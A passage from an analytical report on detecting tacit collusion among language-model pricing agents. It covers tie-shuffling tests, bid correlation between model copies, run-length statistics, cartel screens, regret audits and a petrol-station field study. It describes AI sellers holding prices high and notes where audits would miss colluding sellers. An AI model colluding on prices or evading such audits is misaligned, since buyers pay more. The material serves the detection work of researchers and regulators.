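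An observer with records from several sessions can allow for such schedules by comparing A's bids in one session with B's bids in another, round by round. Each session is a separate run of the market with fresh sellers that have no information about the other runs, so ties between these two sellers cannot come from interaction. Twenty sessions give 20 real pairs, in which both sellers come from the same session, and 380 artificial pairs, in which they come from different sessions.

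If the real pairs tie no more often than the artificial ones, the sellers' separate habits are enough to explain the ties. If the real pairs tie much more often, something within each session links the two bids. In the fixed-schedule example, real and artificial pairs both tie 100% of the time, so the shuffling test avoids the formula's error.

To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the observer can reassign the B sellers to the A sellers in every possible way and count how often this produces at least as many ties as the real pairs. Five sessions allow 120 assignments, but three allow only six, so with three even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in six. The sessions must have the same costs, ceiling and price grid, or the reassigned pairs would differ from the real ones for reasons unrelated to the sellers.

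The test has two limits, and both are serious for the question of coordination.

Sellers that react to a shared history can make correlated bids without colluding. Suppose no buyer comes in 30% of rounds, at different times in each session, and both sellers bid 9 after such a round and 10 after any other. The real pairs tie in every round, while the artificial pairs tie in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of rounds. The difference of 42 percentage points comes entirely from the buyer's absences, because neither seller considers its rival's bids. Competition can also produce excess ties. If two short-sighted sellers tie at 10 and then each bid one below the other's last bid, they will tie again at 9, 8, 7 and 6.

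The test's other limit is that it needs bids to vary. If the sellers in every session always bid 10, real and artificial pairs tie equally often, so the test finds no excess, whether the sellers are simply fixed on that price or are enforcing it. The test therefore cannot help explain thirty straight ties at 10, the record that most needs explaining. It is more useful in markets where bids differ between sessions or change within them.

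### Correlation between copies of one model

Even when bids rarely match exactly, they may move up and down together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this movement language models share. In the study, 20 models from 19 developers bid in a first-price auction for artificial orders. Each model ran with three different prompts, which made 60 bidders. Each bidder faced the same 200 orders at each of five settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

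Bidders that see the same order will naturally bid more if it is attractive. The researchers therefore predicted each bid from six features of the order, including its size and urgency, and compared only the residuals, the parts the prediction missed. Their strictest version let the features combine in complicated ways and tested each prediction on orders not used to fit it.

At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was +0.053 between two deployments of one model and +0.0001 between different models. When the prediction used only two of the six features, the same-model correlation was +0.110, so about half of the similarity left unexplained by that prediction was a common response to the order.

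| Sampling temperature | Correlation within one model | 95% interval | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

Higher temperatures weakened the link between copies. In a test that compared temperatures within each developer's models, a trend this clear would appear 0.2% of the time if temperature had no effect. Taken individually, however, only the link at temperature 0.3 was clearly different from zero, and it ranged from −0.05 to +0.17 across developers.

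These correlations are small. In the example where independent sellers tie 44% of the time, a correlation of 0.053 would typically raise the rate to about 47%, or less than one extra tie every thirty rounds. An observer would need more than a thousand rounds to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence. Shared variation of this size can't explain why two sellers tie in almost every round.

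The experiment did not measure shared habits, so they might still explain matching bids. Xu and colleagues removed models that bid nearly the same amount every time, since a constant bid leaves no variation to correlate. Two copies that always open at the same price would therefore have been dropped. The copies also received different prompts, whereas sellers in a self-play market often share one. Many of the models were small or old, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so newer models could behave differently.

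The near-zero correlation between different models may not carry over to other tasks either. Xu and colleagues contrast it with a forecasting study in which errors correlated at 0.77 to 0.78 across independently developed models. They suggest this is because competent forecasters approach the same right answer, while bidding has no right answer. But the worked market is simple enough to have something close to one, since any model given the rules can calculate that 10 is the monopoly price. Sellers running different models could therefore reach the same bid by the same calculation.

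Xu and colleagues propose higher temperatures as a possible remedy for correlated bidding. Raising the temperature is less useful as a test for coordination, because it could change the sellers' bids whether or not they coordinate. The added randomness would break up ties between two sellers that merely share a habit, and it would also produce accidental undercuts, which could set off price wars between sellers that enforce a high price.

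### Correlation among ordinary bidders

To judge whether a correlation is suspicious, an observer must know how strongly bids correlate in a market without collusion. Xu and colleagues looked for such a benchmark in auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where specialist firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid for the right to add them to the chain. The data covered 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days. Builders do not run language models, so the measurements show how bids depend on one another in a working auction, but not how language models would bid there.

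The baseline correlation between bidders was very high. Even after the researchers accounted for public information and removed pairs that appeared to share an operator, a screen would have needed a correlation threshold of 0.81 to flag only 5% of the remaining pairs. Also removing pairs that bid at nearly the same moment, on the unproven assumption that they shared infrastructure, lowered that threshold to 0.50. With 20,000 shared rounds, sampling error alone would have required a threshold of only about 0.026.

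More data does not solve this problem. For 55 pairs with at least 3,000 auctions in common, increasing the sample from 100 auctions to 3,000 lowered the correlation that chance could produce from 0.153 to 0.028, but the level exceeded by the top 5% of actual pairs fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. The researchers describe these pairs as lawful or unattributed, so the benchmark could include undetected collusion.

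Much of the strongest dependence arose because one operator bid under several names. Five pairs of identities had correlations of up to 0.992 and hardly ever overtook each other's leading bids, and each pair belonged to a single operator. A screen for collusion would have flagged them first, although bidding under several names is lawful there. Correlation was much better at finding common ownership than collusion. On one day's data, a correlation threshold of 0.80 picked out 96% of the pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others, though the known pairs came from only six operators. Grouping 40 identities into 23 operators more than tripled measured market concentration.

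Xu and colleagues also conclude that tests that examine one bidder at a time can miss coordination in the relation between bids. Comparing bidders is therefore necessary, but it does not always reveal a cartel. In *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, Imhof (2017) applied two tests devised by Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye, one of which checks whether bids are correlated in ways that costs do not explain. In the case he studied, every firm belonged to the cartel and the cartel had rigged every contract, yet the tests often failed to reject the hypothesis of competition.

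## Short runs of high prices

A count of ties ignores the order of the rounds, though the order can seem more informative. For example, A and B might bid different prices for most of a session and then both bid 10 three times in a row. How surprising such a run is depends mostly on how often each seller repeats its own last bid.

### The chance of a run

Suppose each seller bids 10 in 30% of rounds, independently of the other seller and of its own earlier bids. Both then bid 10 in 9% of rounds. The chance that they do so in three given rounds is 0.09³, or about 0.07%, so coincidence looks like a poor explanation.

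But sellers rarely choose afresh every round. Suppose a seller at 10 stays there with probability 0.8, and a seller at any other price moves to 10 with probability 0.086. Each still bids 10 in 30% of rounds and still ignores its rival. Once both are at 10, they both stay with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a joint run lasts 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.8 rounds on average, and 17% of joint runs reach five rounds. The chance that both bid 10 in three given consecutive rounds rises to 3.7%, about fifty times the earlier figure.

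In general, if each seller stays with probability *s*, a joint run reaches *k* rounds with probability *s*²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.

| Chance that a seller stays at 10 | Average joint run | Runs that reach 5 rounds | Runs that reach 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no persistence) | 1.1 rounds | 0.007% | practically none |
| 0.80 | 2.8 rounds | 17% | 0.0002% |
| 0.90 | 5.3 rounds | 43% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 rounds | 66% | 5% |
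| 0.99 | 50.3 rounds | 92% | 56% |

Language-model sellers differ greatly in how long they hold a price. After round 30, Lee's Claude sellers changed their price in 3% of rounds, his Gemini sellers in 8%, his GPT sellers in 23% and his DeepSeek sellers in 27%. Copies of the same model also differed. About two fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price after round 30, so the rest must have changed theirs in about 5% of rounds.

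An observer can't safely estimate persistence from the market under suspicion. If A stays at 10 because of how B might react to a change, its record in that market will show high persistence, and the calculation will then treat the effect of B's possible reaction as A's independent habit. The estimate should come from A's play in other markets or against other rivals, such as a program that bids at random. Lee's figures are unsuitable because his sellers faced rivals that could react to them.

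The estimate should also account for what the seller earned. Suppose each seller stays at 10 with probability 0.95 after a round with a sale and 0.4 after a round without one. If each sold in half of its rounds at 10 in other markets, its average probability of staying at 10 was 0.675. Using that average for both sellers would give only a 4% chance that a joint run reaches five rounds. But both sellers make a sale in every round of a joint run, so the correct figure is 66%, even though each reacts only to its own sales and not to its rival's price.

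### Undercuts, endings and selection

Even a long run of high prices can't show whether sellers punish undercutting if neither undercuts the other. After round 30, Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers together set about 75,000 prices, but the evidence on whether they retaliate comes only from the 705 times a rival newly undercut one of them.

Leaving out runs that are still going when an experiment ends, or treating them as finished, tends to make the estimated average length too low. Suppose a 40-round session contains joint runs of 3, 5 and 2 rounds, and another that has lasted 12 rounds when the session closes. The three finished runs average 3.3 rounds, but this leaves out the longest run. Treating that run as finished raises the average to 5.5, which is still too low. A better method is to divide the number of runs that ended by the number of chances they had to end. The finished runs had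 10 chances and the unfinished run had 11, since the session closed before a 13th round could show whether it had ended at 12. Three runs ended in those 21 chances. If the chance of ending is constant, it is about one in seven per round, which gives an average run of about 7 rounds.

Stopping a session as soon as prices look settled also cuts runs short. Lee's program offered such a rule, but he didn't use it because a pilot showed that it would have missed late price changes and affected models differently. A fixed session length can also mislead. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion took longer to emerge with more sellers, and that five sellers did not reach sustained collusion before the experiment ended. The result doesn't show whether they would have done so with more time.

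The 0.07% calculated above applies only to three rounds that the observer named in advance. A three-round run could begin at any of 198 places in a 200-round session. Even if sellers choose afresh every round, the chance of at least one such run is about 12% in one session and about 93% across twenty. If sellers stay at 10 with probability 0.8, the observer should expect about one joint run of five or more rounds per 200-round session. If three joint bids of 9 would have seemed just as striking, the observer has to allow for those too. The observer can account for all these possibilities by simulating many sets of sessions in which each seller bids independently according to its own habits, then comparing the longest run in the real sessions with the longest in each simulated set.

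Published price paths need similar caution, because a single path doesn't show how much sessions vary. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) shows one representative 300-round path for each market of three language-model sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 approaches the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stays there, GPT-5 recovers from a price war mid-session, and Llama 3.1 8B ends below cost. Of Lee's 20 markets with four DeepSeek sellers, five ended near monopoly profit, ten near the competitive level and five in between, so a single path from that experiment could have shown any of these outcomes.

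### How long is long enough

Language-model experiments usually last a few hundred rounds, partly because each price requires a paid call to the model. Bichler and colleagues ran sellers given raw histories for up to 300 rounds, and most sellers given summaries for 2,000 rounds. In their markets without language models, two algorithms that could calculate what every alternative price would have earned settled at competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. Markets of algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed a median of about 600,000 rounds, and some needed several million. If sellers set one price a day, 600,000 rounds would take more than 1,600 years, compared with ten months for 300 rounds.

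How to interpret a high price in round 300 therefore depends on the seller. A bandit algorithm is still experimenting at that point, so a run of high prices is weak evidence of where its prices will settle. Some language-model sellers stop adjusting their prices within 30 rounds, but that doesn't prove they have finished learning.

An experiment with people shows that early rounds can be misleading. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), groups of two or three played 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, while earlier experiments of this type had lasted around 50. The players chose quantities instead of prices, so lower output meant a higher price. They saw everyone's output and profit but did not know the formula that linked them.

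Within 50 rounds the markets were highly competitive, as in the earlier studies. Output then began to fall. It often reached the one-shot equilibrium after about 100 rounds and kept falling without a pause, until pairs were close to full collusion. An experimenter who stopped at round 50 would have reported stable competition.

### Price paths and their rival readings

The order in which sellers change their bids can be more informative than the length of a run. Suppose A and B are tied at 6 and A raises its bid to 10. A gives up a profit of 1 in that round, while B makes the whole sale and earns 2. If B then also bids 10, each earns 3. A may have been inviting B to raise its price, and B may have accepted, but B could also be copying A's last bid or trying a higher price for its own reasons.

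Davis, Korenok and Reilly (2009), in *Cooperation without Coordination*, tried to identify deliberate invitations among human sellers. Each of three sellers could supply four units at a cost of $2, and a computerised buyer took seven units at any price up to $6. The two sellers with the lowest prices could meet this demand, so the third sold nothing. Competition would have driven prices to the permitted minimum of $3.

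The researchers paid sellers to forecast their rivals' highest price. A seller that priced above its forecast expected to sell nothing, so the researchers counted its price as a signal to the others to charge more. They found considerably more signalling than with the usual measure, which classifies a price by comparing it with the previous round's prices. Rivals tended to respond at once, but the amount of signalling barely correlated with how collusive a market became. The sellers' own tendency to cooperate mattered more, and it was fairly stable from one market to another.

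A price increase that a rival follows is therefore weak evidence of lasting coordination, at least among people, because the rival may soon undercut it. The result also supports measuring each seller's habits elsewhere before interpreting its behaviour in one market. An experimenter could also ask language-model sellers to forecast their rivals' prices, but a price above the forecast would be harder to interpret if the sellers did not know demand. Lee's sellers, for instance, might knowingly charge more than their rivals to find out how many customers they would lose.

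People can also keep prices high without a continuing relationship. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2002) matched bidders at random rather than in fixed groups, which makes it hard to punish a particular rival later. Prices came close to the one-shot equilibrium with three or four competitors but stayed much higher with two. Prices were also higher when bidders learned the losing bids, and Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest signalling as the reason.

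Suppose A bids 10, B responds by bidding 9, and A goes back to 6. A may have offered to cooperate and been refused, or it may equally have tested a price and lost the sale. Repeated attempts help a little to separate these explanations, since a seller that judges prices by past profit should try 10 less often after each failure. A seller willing to give up profit now for later cooperation might keep trying, but so might one that simply favours the ceiling price.

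*A fall and a recovery.* Prices that drop after a cut and later recover look like punishment followed by forgiveness. GPT-5's mid-session price war in *Faithful yet Collusive* has this shape, but so do the recurrent high-price episodes of Cho and Williams's short-sighted learners. The pattern could also be an Edgeworth cycle, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until they have little profit left to lose and one of them jumps back to a high price. In the worked market, a seller that leaves a tie at 5 to bid 10 gives up only 0.5. Bichler and colleagues' run with three raw-history sellers resembles such a cycle, with the winning price mostly moving between about 0.11, roughly the competitive level, and 0.35, just below the ceiling.

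Changes over a session can help rule out a mechanical cycle. Friedman and colleagues found that players' collusive spells grew longer while their punishment phases became shorter and more effective, which such a cycle would not explain. But the players did not appear to use trigger strategies. Their behaviour fitted two simpler rules: match the others' output, and continue any change that raised their own profit but reverse any that lowered it. Matching made deviations unprofitable whether or not anyone intended it as punishment.

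*A high opening that decays.* During the first 30 rounds of Lee's markets, a Gemini seller priced ten cents above its cheapest rival cut its price by about four cents in the next round. After round 30, it cut its price by about half a cent. The sellers may have learned to defend the price at which they settled, or they may just have stopped adjusting there. Lee's finding that settled Gemini and Claude sellers rarely respond to undercuts favours the second explanation. In a shorter session, a run of high prices might just be left over from the opening bids.

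If a high price lasts until a known final round and then drops, the drop does not prove that sellers had worked out a punishment scheme. Friedman and colleagues saw clear end effects, which they take as proof that players knew when the game would end and that deviating was profitable. Yet the same players never learned their best response to every level of rival output. A language model's training text also probably includes textbook accounts of backward induction, so the model might cut its price in the last round because that is the standard answer, whatever it expects of its rival.

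### A standard for reporting price paths

An experiment should treat each session, rather than each round, as one independent observation. Lee divided rounds 51 to 200 of each session into three segments and found that 75% to 99% of the variation in the profit index was between sessions. If that share is 90%, a session's three segments together provide about as much information as 1.07 independent observations.

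Twenty sessions per condition is a reasonable minimum. If none of five sessions shows a price collapse, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. If none of twenty does, the limit falls to 14%. Lee ran his sessions in two batches of ten, on consecutive days with identical settings. In the markets that combined two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the sellers captured 5% of the monopoly gain in the first batch and 65% in the second.

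Pilot sessions should run longer than the main ones to check whether prices keep changing. Lee's pilot lasted 300 rounds and covered the markets with four copies of one model. Results were essentially the same in rounds 151 to 200 and rounds 251 to 300, which supported his choice of 200 rounds. The experience of Friedman and colleagues suggests extending at least a few sessions to a thousand rounds or more before calling a price stable.

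The sellers should not know when the market will close, unless the experiment is testing the end effect. Leaving the closing date out of the prompt may not be enough. Lee withheld it, but each message included the current round number, so a seller could still guess a likely stopping point, such as round 100 or 200. Randomizing the length of each session would make such guesses less useful.

Before collecting data, researchers should write down which rounds they will analyse, which prices count as high, the minimum length of a run and how they will treat unfinished runs. Analysing the last 100 rounds instead of the last 50 would have made little difference for most of Lee's markets, but would have raised the four-model market's share of the monopoly gain from 2% to 15%.

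Finally, researchers should show the price path and outcome of every session, as Lee did. The 72% average for his markets with four Gemini sellers combines sixteen sessions near monopoly profit with four in which the sellers earned less than they would have at the competitive price.

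## Statistical tests on bid records

Regulators and researchers often have only the records of a past market. They can't rerun the market with a different rival, and they usually don't know the sellers' costs. They can test whether the bids are consistent with competition, but that is a different question from whether the sellers are enforcing a high price.

### Stable prices and stable shares

A cartel screen is a statistic that an outsider computes from market records to identify markets worth investigating. Traditional screens flag stable prices and stable market shares. A cartel has reason to keep prices stable because its members need a new understanding for every price change, and to keep shares stable because a fixed division of sales lets each member check that the others are complying. Competing firms change their prices when their costs change, and a firm whose costs fall takes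 business from its rivals.

Neither screen helps in the worked market, because a tie at 10 and a competitive tie at 6 both have no price variance and give each seller half the sales. Price variance would be more informative if costs changed. If the sellers' cost moved between 4 and 5, the highest competitive tie would move between 6 and 7, while colluding sellers could stay at 10. But a seller that bids the ceiling out of habit would also stay at 10, and many language-model sellers, including Lee's Claude sellers, hardly change their prices anyway.

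Other tests compare prices with a model of competition. Hespanhol (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, argues that tests assuming perfect equilibrium generally produce too many false positives, because firms make mistakes and no model fits a market exactly. Hespanhol instead assumes that competitive prices are near equilibrium most of the time and occasionally far from it. The regulator estimates the demand functions that bring the observed prices as close to equilibrium as possible, then rejects the hypothesis of competition if the remaining gaps don't follow the expected distribution. Sellers who tie at 10 because they stopped experimenting too early are also out of equilibrium, so a rejection doesn't show that anyone is colluding.

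### Missing close bids

In 2022, Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner found that suspicious procurement auctions lacked bids close to the winning bid.

Suppose a contractor bids 9.00 in each of 100 auctions. The lowest rival bid is below 8.70 in 50 of them and above 9.30 in the other 50, which the contractor wins. If it had bid 9.29 every time, it would have won the same 50 auctions and earned 0.29 more in each, whatever its costs were.

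When the lowest bid wins, a firm that raises its bid earns more if it still wins, but it loses the sale if a rival's bid lies between its old bid and its new one. A competing firm should therefore raise its bid until the risk of losing outweighs the gain. If no rival ever bids in that range, the firm could earn more by bidding higher, without risking the sale. A wide gap between the winning bid and the next-lowest bid in a single auction means little, because the winner didn't know what its rivals would bid. Over many auctions, a competing firm should discover that it can charge more.

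A bidding ring that chooses the winner in advance has a reason to keep its other members' bids well above the winner's. The gap prevents a small error from giving the contract to the wrong firm.

Chassang and his co-authors turned this reasoning into a formal test. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), the test uses every firm's bids, allows a firm's costs to differ between auctions, and is based on what would have happened if the firm had changed all its bids by the same percentage.

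An outsider who looked only for missing close bids would overlook the tie at 10, where the bids are identical and the ceiling prevents a higher one. A seller could gain there only by bidding lower. Each seller earns (10 − *c*)/2 in the tie, where *c* is its cost, and would earn 9 − *c* by bidding 9, so the lower bid is more profitable only if *c* is below 8. The outsider therefore needs an upper limit on costs to reject competition in this case.

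### The regret audit

Regret is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing its past bids according to a fixed rule, if its rivals' bids had stayed the same. If A and B tie at 10 for ten rounds, A earns 30. Bidding 9 throughout would have earned it 50, so its regret is 20, or 2 per round.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing pricing algorithms for what they call calibrated regret, also known as swap regret:

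$$R = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\right]$$

One test measures a seller's regret, which is how much more profit per round it could have earned by applying the best fixed rule for replacing each price it charged with another. The seller counts as non-collusive if this regret shrinks towards zero over time. The reasoning is that a seller already responding about as well as it can to its market isn't holding back for its rivals' benefit. Any seller can meet this standard on its own, whatever the others do.

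An auditor who knows all the bids and the market's rules can calculate regret exactly, as in the ten-round example. Hartline et al. designed their test for auditors who have less information. In each round, the seller's software records the price it charged, the amount it sold and the probability it had given to every possible price. The auditor uses these records and doesn't need the source code or the rivals' prices.

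The auditor can use the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged. Suppose A bids 10 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1, while B always bids 10. Over 1,000 rounds, A bids 9 about 100 times and sells one unit each time. The auditor divides each of those sales by 0.1 and averages over all 1,000 rounds, which correctly gives one unit per round at a price of 9. The same method gives half a unit at 10. Bidding 9 instead of 10 would have raised A's profit from 3 to 5 in 90% of rounds, so A's regret is 1.8 per round.

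### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 test works only if the seller gives every price some probability in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and makes a worst-case assumption about prices the seller never tried. Because demand cannot rise with price, the auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller did try, or a full unit if the seller tried no lower price.

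Testing for worst-case regret puts the burden of proof on the seller. Suppose A and B tie at 6, which is a competitive outcome, and A never bids anything else. A's records don't rule out the possibility that it could have sold the same half unit at 10 and earned 3 instead of 1. Its worst-case regret is therefore 2 per round, the same as for a seller that always ties at 10. A can clear itself by occasionally bidding 7. It will sell nothing at that price, which shows that it would also have sold nothing at 8, 9 or 10.

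### Error control and the amount of data

The auditor chooses a target *r* and an error probability α. With enough data, a seller whose worst-case regret is at most *r* passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose worst-case regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. A sufficient number of rounds is

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

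where *k* is the number of prices, *p̄* the highest price and π the smallest probability that the seller gives to any price it uses.

In the example market, *k* is 7 and *p̄* is 10. With a target of 1, an error probability of 5% and a seller that gives every price a probability of at least 5%, the formula requires about 33 million rounds. The auditor also adds a margin of error to the estimated regret so that sellers don't pass on too little evidence. After 300 rounds, this margin would be about 330 per round, though no seller can earn more than 6. No seller could pass before about 8 million rounds, however well it behaved.

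Trying every price also reduces profit. A seller in a competitive tie at 6 would lose a quarter of its profit by giving each of the other prices a 5% probability. Lowering that probability to 1% would cut the loss to 5% of profit but raise the number of rounds required to about 760 million. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is large and say that the method suits online markets with very frequent transactions. In the short sessions typical of language-model experiments, an audit is practical only if the researcher can calculate what other bids would have earned.

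### Unknown costs

If the auditor knows only a range of possible costs, it uses the cost at which the seller's regret is lowest. For the tie at 10, regret per round is (8 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the seller's cost. This is 2 at the true cost of 4, 0.5 at a cost of 7 and zero at 8. An auditor that considers a cost of 8 plausible would therefore pass two colluding sellers.

The 2025 paper shows that a seller can pass the audit with prices above those in the most profitable equilibrium, without anyone lying about costs. In 100 simulations of a million rounds each, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in that equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass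 if the auditor thought 0.3 was possible. The paper recommends investigating the industry to narrow the range of possible costs.

### External and swap regret

External regret compares a seller's profit with the most it could have earned by charging one fixed price in every round. Swap regret compares it with the most the seller could have earned by choosing a separate replacement for each price it used. The two are equal if the seller always bids the same price, but can differ widely if its price varies.

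Suppose the buyer will pay at most 6 in five of ten rounds, and A knows which ones. B always bids 10. A bids 6 in those five rounds and 10 in the others, tying with B.

| A's bids | Profit in the five rounds with a limit of 6 | Profit in the five rounds with a limit of 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 10, depending on the buyer | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Always 6 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always 9 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
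| 6 or 9, depending on the buyer | 10 | 25 | 35 |

No fixed bid would have earned A more than 25, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 1 per round, because it could have replaced its bids of 10 with 9 and kept its bids of 6. An auditor who measured only external regret would pass A even though it never undercuts B's high price. The example is adapted from one the 2024 paper uses to argue for swap regret, the stricter measure.

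B has external regret in this example and would fail either audit. But the 2025 paper proves that in some markets both sellers can have vanishing external regret and still earn more than in any equilibrium, even if neither has private information about buyers. In the proof, one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm that rarely chooses a price whose total past profit is clearly below another's, and the other seller exploits this.

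Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why such learners are vulnerable. They score each action by its total payoff over all past rounds, so when a rival changes a long-standing behaviour, they keep using out-of-date totals. An algorithm that minimises swap regret keeps separate totals for the rounds in which it chose each action, so it responds to the change sooner.

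The choice between external and swap regret matters most in markets with few sellers. According to earlier results summarized in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), prices approach the competitive level as the number of sellers grows if all sellers have vanishing external regret, and the outcome is fully competitive if they all have vanishing swap regret. In the worked market, a lasting tie at 7 or above would leave both sellers with swap regret, so an audit of both with known costs would flag it.

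The audit has to test both sellers. Suppose B always bids 10 and A always bids 9. A has no regret, because 9 is the best reply to 10. B earns nothing but could have earned 4 a round by bidding 8, so only B fails the audit, even though A charges the buyer 9.

### What a failed audit means

Hartline and his co-authors define a false positive as a competitive algorithm that fails their test, and a false negative as an algorithm that supports high prices but passes. These definitions suit a regulator who wants lower prices. A regulator looking for tacit collusion would count the errors differently, as the table shows for sellers in a market that publishes all bids.

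| Seller | Regret per round | Audit result | Correct as a test for tacit collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties at 10 and would punish a cut | 2 | Fail | Yes |
| Ties at 10 after too few experiments | 2 | Fail | No, a false positive |
| Ties at 10 out of habit | 2 | Fail | No, a false positive |
| Ties at 10 and would punish a cut, but the auditor allows a cost of 8 | 0 | Pass | No, a false negative |
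| Ties at 6 | 0 | Pass | Yes |

The audit identifies conduct to correct but doesn't establish its cause. Hartline acknowledges that a seller that deliberately leads the market to a high price looks the same as an "ignorant seller" who posts one without understanding its effects. He argues that a regulator can reasonably require both to change, because algorithms that avoid swap regret are readily available. The 2025 paper adds that a profit-seeking firm would have little business reason to use an algorithm that doesn't optimise.

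That is a good argument for the audit as a rule of conduct, but it doesn't make a failed audit evidence of coordination.

Ordinary regret holds rivals' bids fixed, so it can't distinguish a seller that keeps its price high because rivals would punish a cut from one that hasn't learned a cut would pay. Policy regret accounts for rivals' reactions. Suppose B follows the trigger strategy with a fallback of 5. If A had bid 9 in all ten rounds, it would have earned 5 in total instead of the 30 it earned by tying at 10. Against a B that always bids 10, it would have earned 50. A's ordinary regret is 2 per round in both cases, but A has reason to regret staying at 10 only if B wouldn't have reacted. An auditor can't calculate policy regret from the ten ties alone. Hartline and colleagues also reject low policy regret as a standard of good conduct, because a seller that colludes successfully can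 have it too.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies an auditor who can examine those reactions by querying copies of the sellers' pricing policies after learning has stopped. The auditor draws a graph of which prices follow which. If sellers in the worked market remember only the last round, the graph has 49 pairs of bids, each with an arrow to the next pair. A record of thirty ties at 10 shows only one of those arrows. For Q-learning sellers, features of the graph, such as how many situations lead directly to the final prices, were strongly correlated with a collusion index. That index measures how profitable the outcome is, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that the graph detects punishment.

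Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms if sellers enforce a high price in only a few markets. Suppose they do so in 20 markets out of 1,000, and a screen flags 80% of those markets and 5% of the others. It flags 16 markets with enforcement and 49 without, so about three quarters of its alarms are false.

### Disputes over auditing one seller at a time

Xu and colleagues warn about tests of one bidder at a time, using the example of an auction in which the highest bid wins. If two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently and 1/2 when they always bid the same amount. The auctioneer receives a quarter less when the bids match, but each bidder's own record looks the same either way. A test of one bidder's record that wrongly flags 5% of independent bidders will therefore flag only 5% of matching bidders, however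 many rounds it covers. In simulations, comparing the two bidders' records reliably revealed the link.

Xu and colleagues argue that regret audits can also miss this conduct. Coordinating bidders have regret, but so do honest bidders whose bids contain random noise, and in the simulations coordination didn't raise regret above that level. An audit lenient enough to pass honest but noisy bidders would therefore also pass the coordinating ones. Xu and colleagues have verified this only in simulations, and the argument depends on the variation in honest bids being noise rather than a sensible response to something the auditor can't see. The objection doesn't apply to a steady tie at 10, which leaves each seller with a regret of 2.

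Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, favor audits that test data from deployed algorithms over the restrictions that some American laws and proposals place on pricing algorithms or the exchange of information between them. The paper proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, learning without swap regret can't always avoid creating valuable information. As a seller adapts, its choices come to reflect what its opponents are doing, and it can earn more than any fixed action would have earned. A ban on all such implicit exchange would therefore also prohibit algorithms that learn to compete. The authors concede that their proof uses worst-case games that may not be typical.

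### Petrol stations in Germany

Records from real markets can also show what happens to prices when firms start using pricing software. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available around 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and similar measures.

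In areas with two competing stations, margins didn't change when only one station adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it. There was no such increase at stations without a local competitor.

If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, margins at isolated stations should have risen too. The results therefore support the view that the software softened competition, but they are less conclusive about how. The year's delay could be the time the algorithms needed to learn to punish price cuts, but algorithms that experimented in step and wrongly estimated that cuts were unprofitable could also take a long time to reach high prices. Quickly matching every price cut would also deter undercutting, but it wouldn't explain the delay.

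A station might also change its pricing pattern for reasons other than adopting software, such as new management, and stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. The researchers addressed the second problem by using adoption decisions across a station's brand to predict adoption at that station. Petrol stations post their prices publicly and can change them several times a day, so they can respond to a rival much faster than sellers who submit sealed bids once per round.

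The experiments by Fish, Keppo, Lee, Bichler and their colleagues can't replace a field study of this kind, because their language-model sellers served simulated buyers. For a comparable study, researchers would need to know when each firm began using a language model and what its costs were. Changes in pricing patterns might be a poor guide to adoption, since some language-model sellers barely change their prices. Records of the model's version and instructions would also help, because both affected prices in the experiments.

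## Messages, private notes and the legal idea of agreement

Bid records don't show why a price is high, so investigators look for communication between the sellers. When the sellers are language models, researchers can read every message and often the notes each seller wrote for itself.

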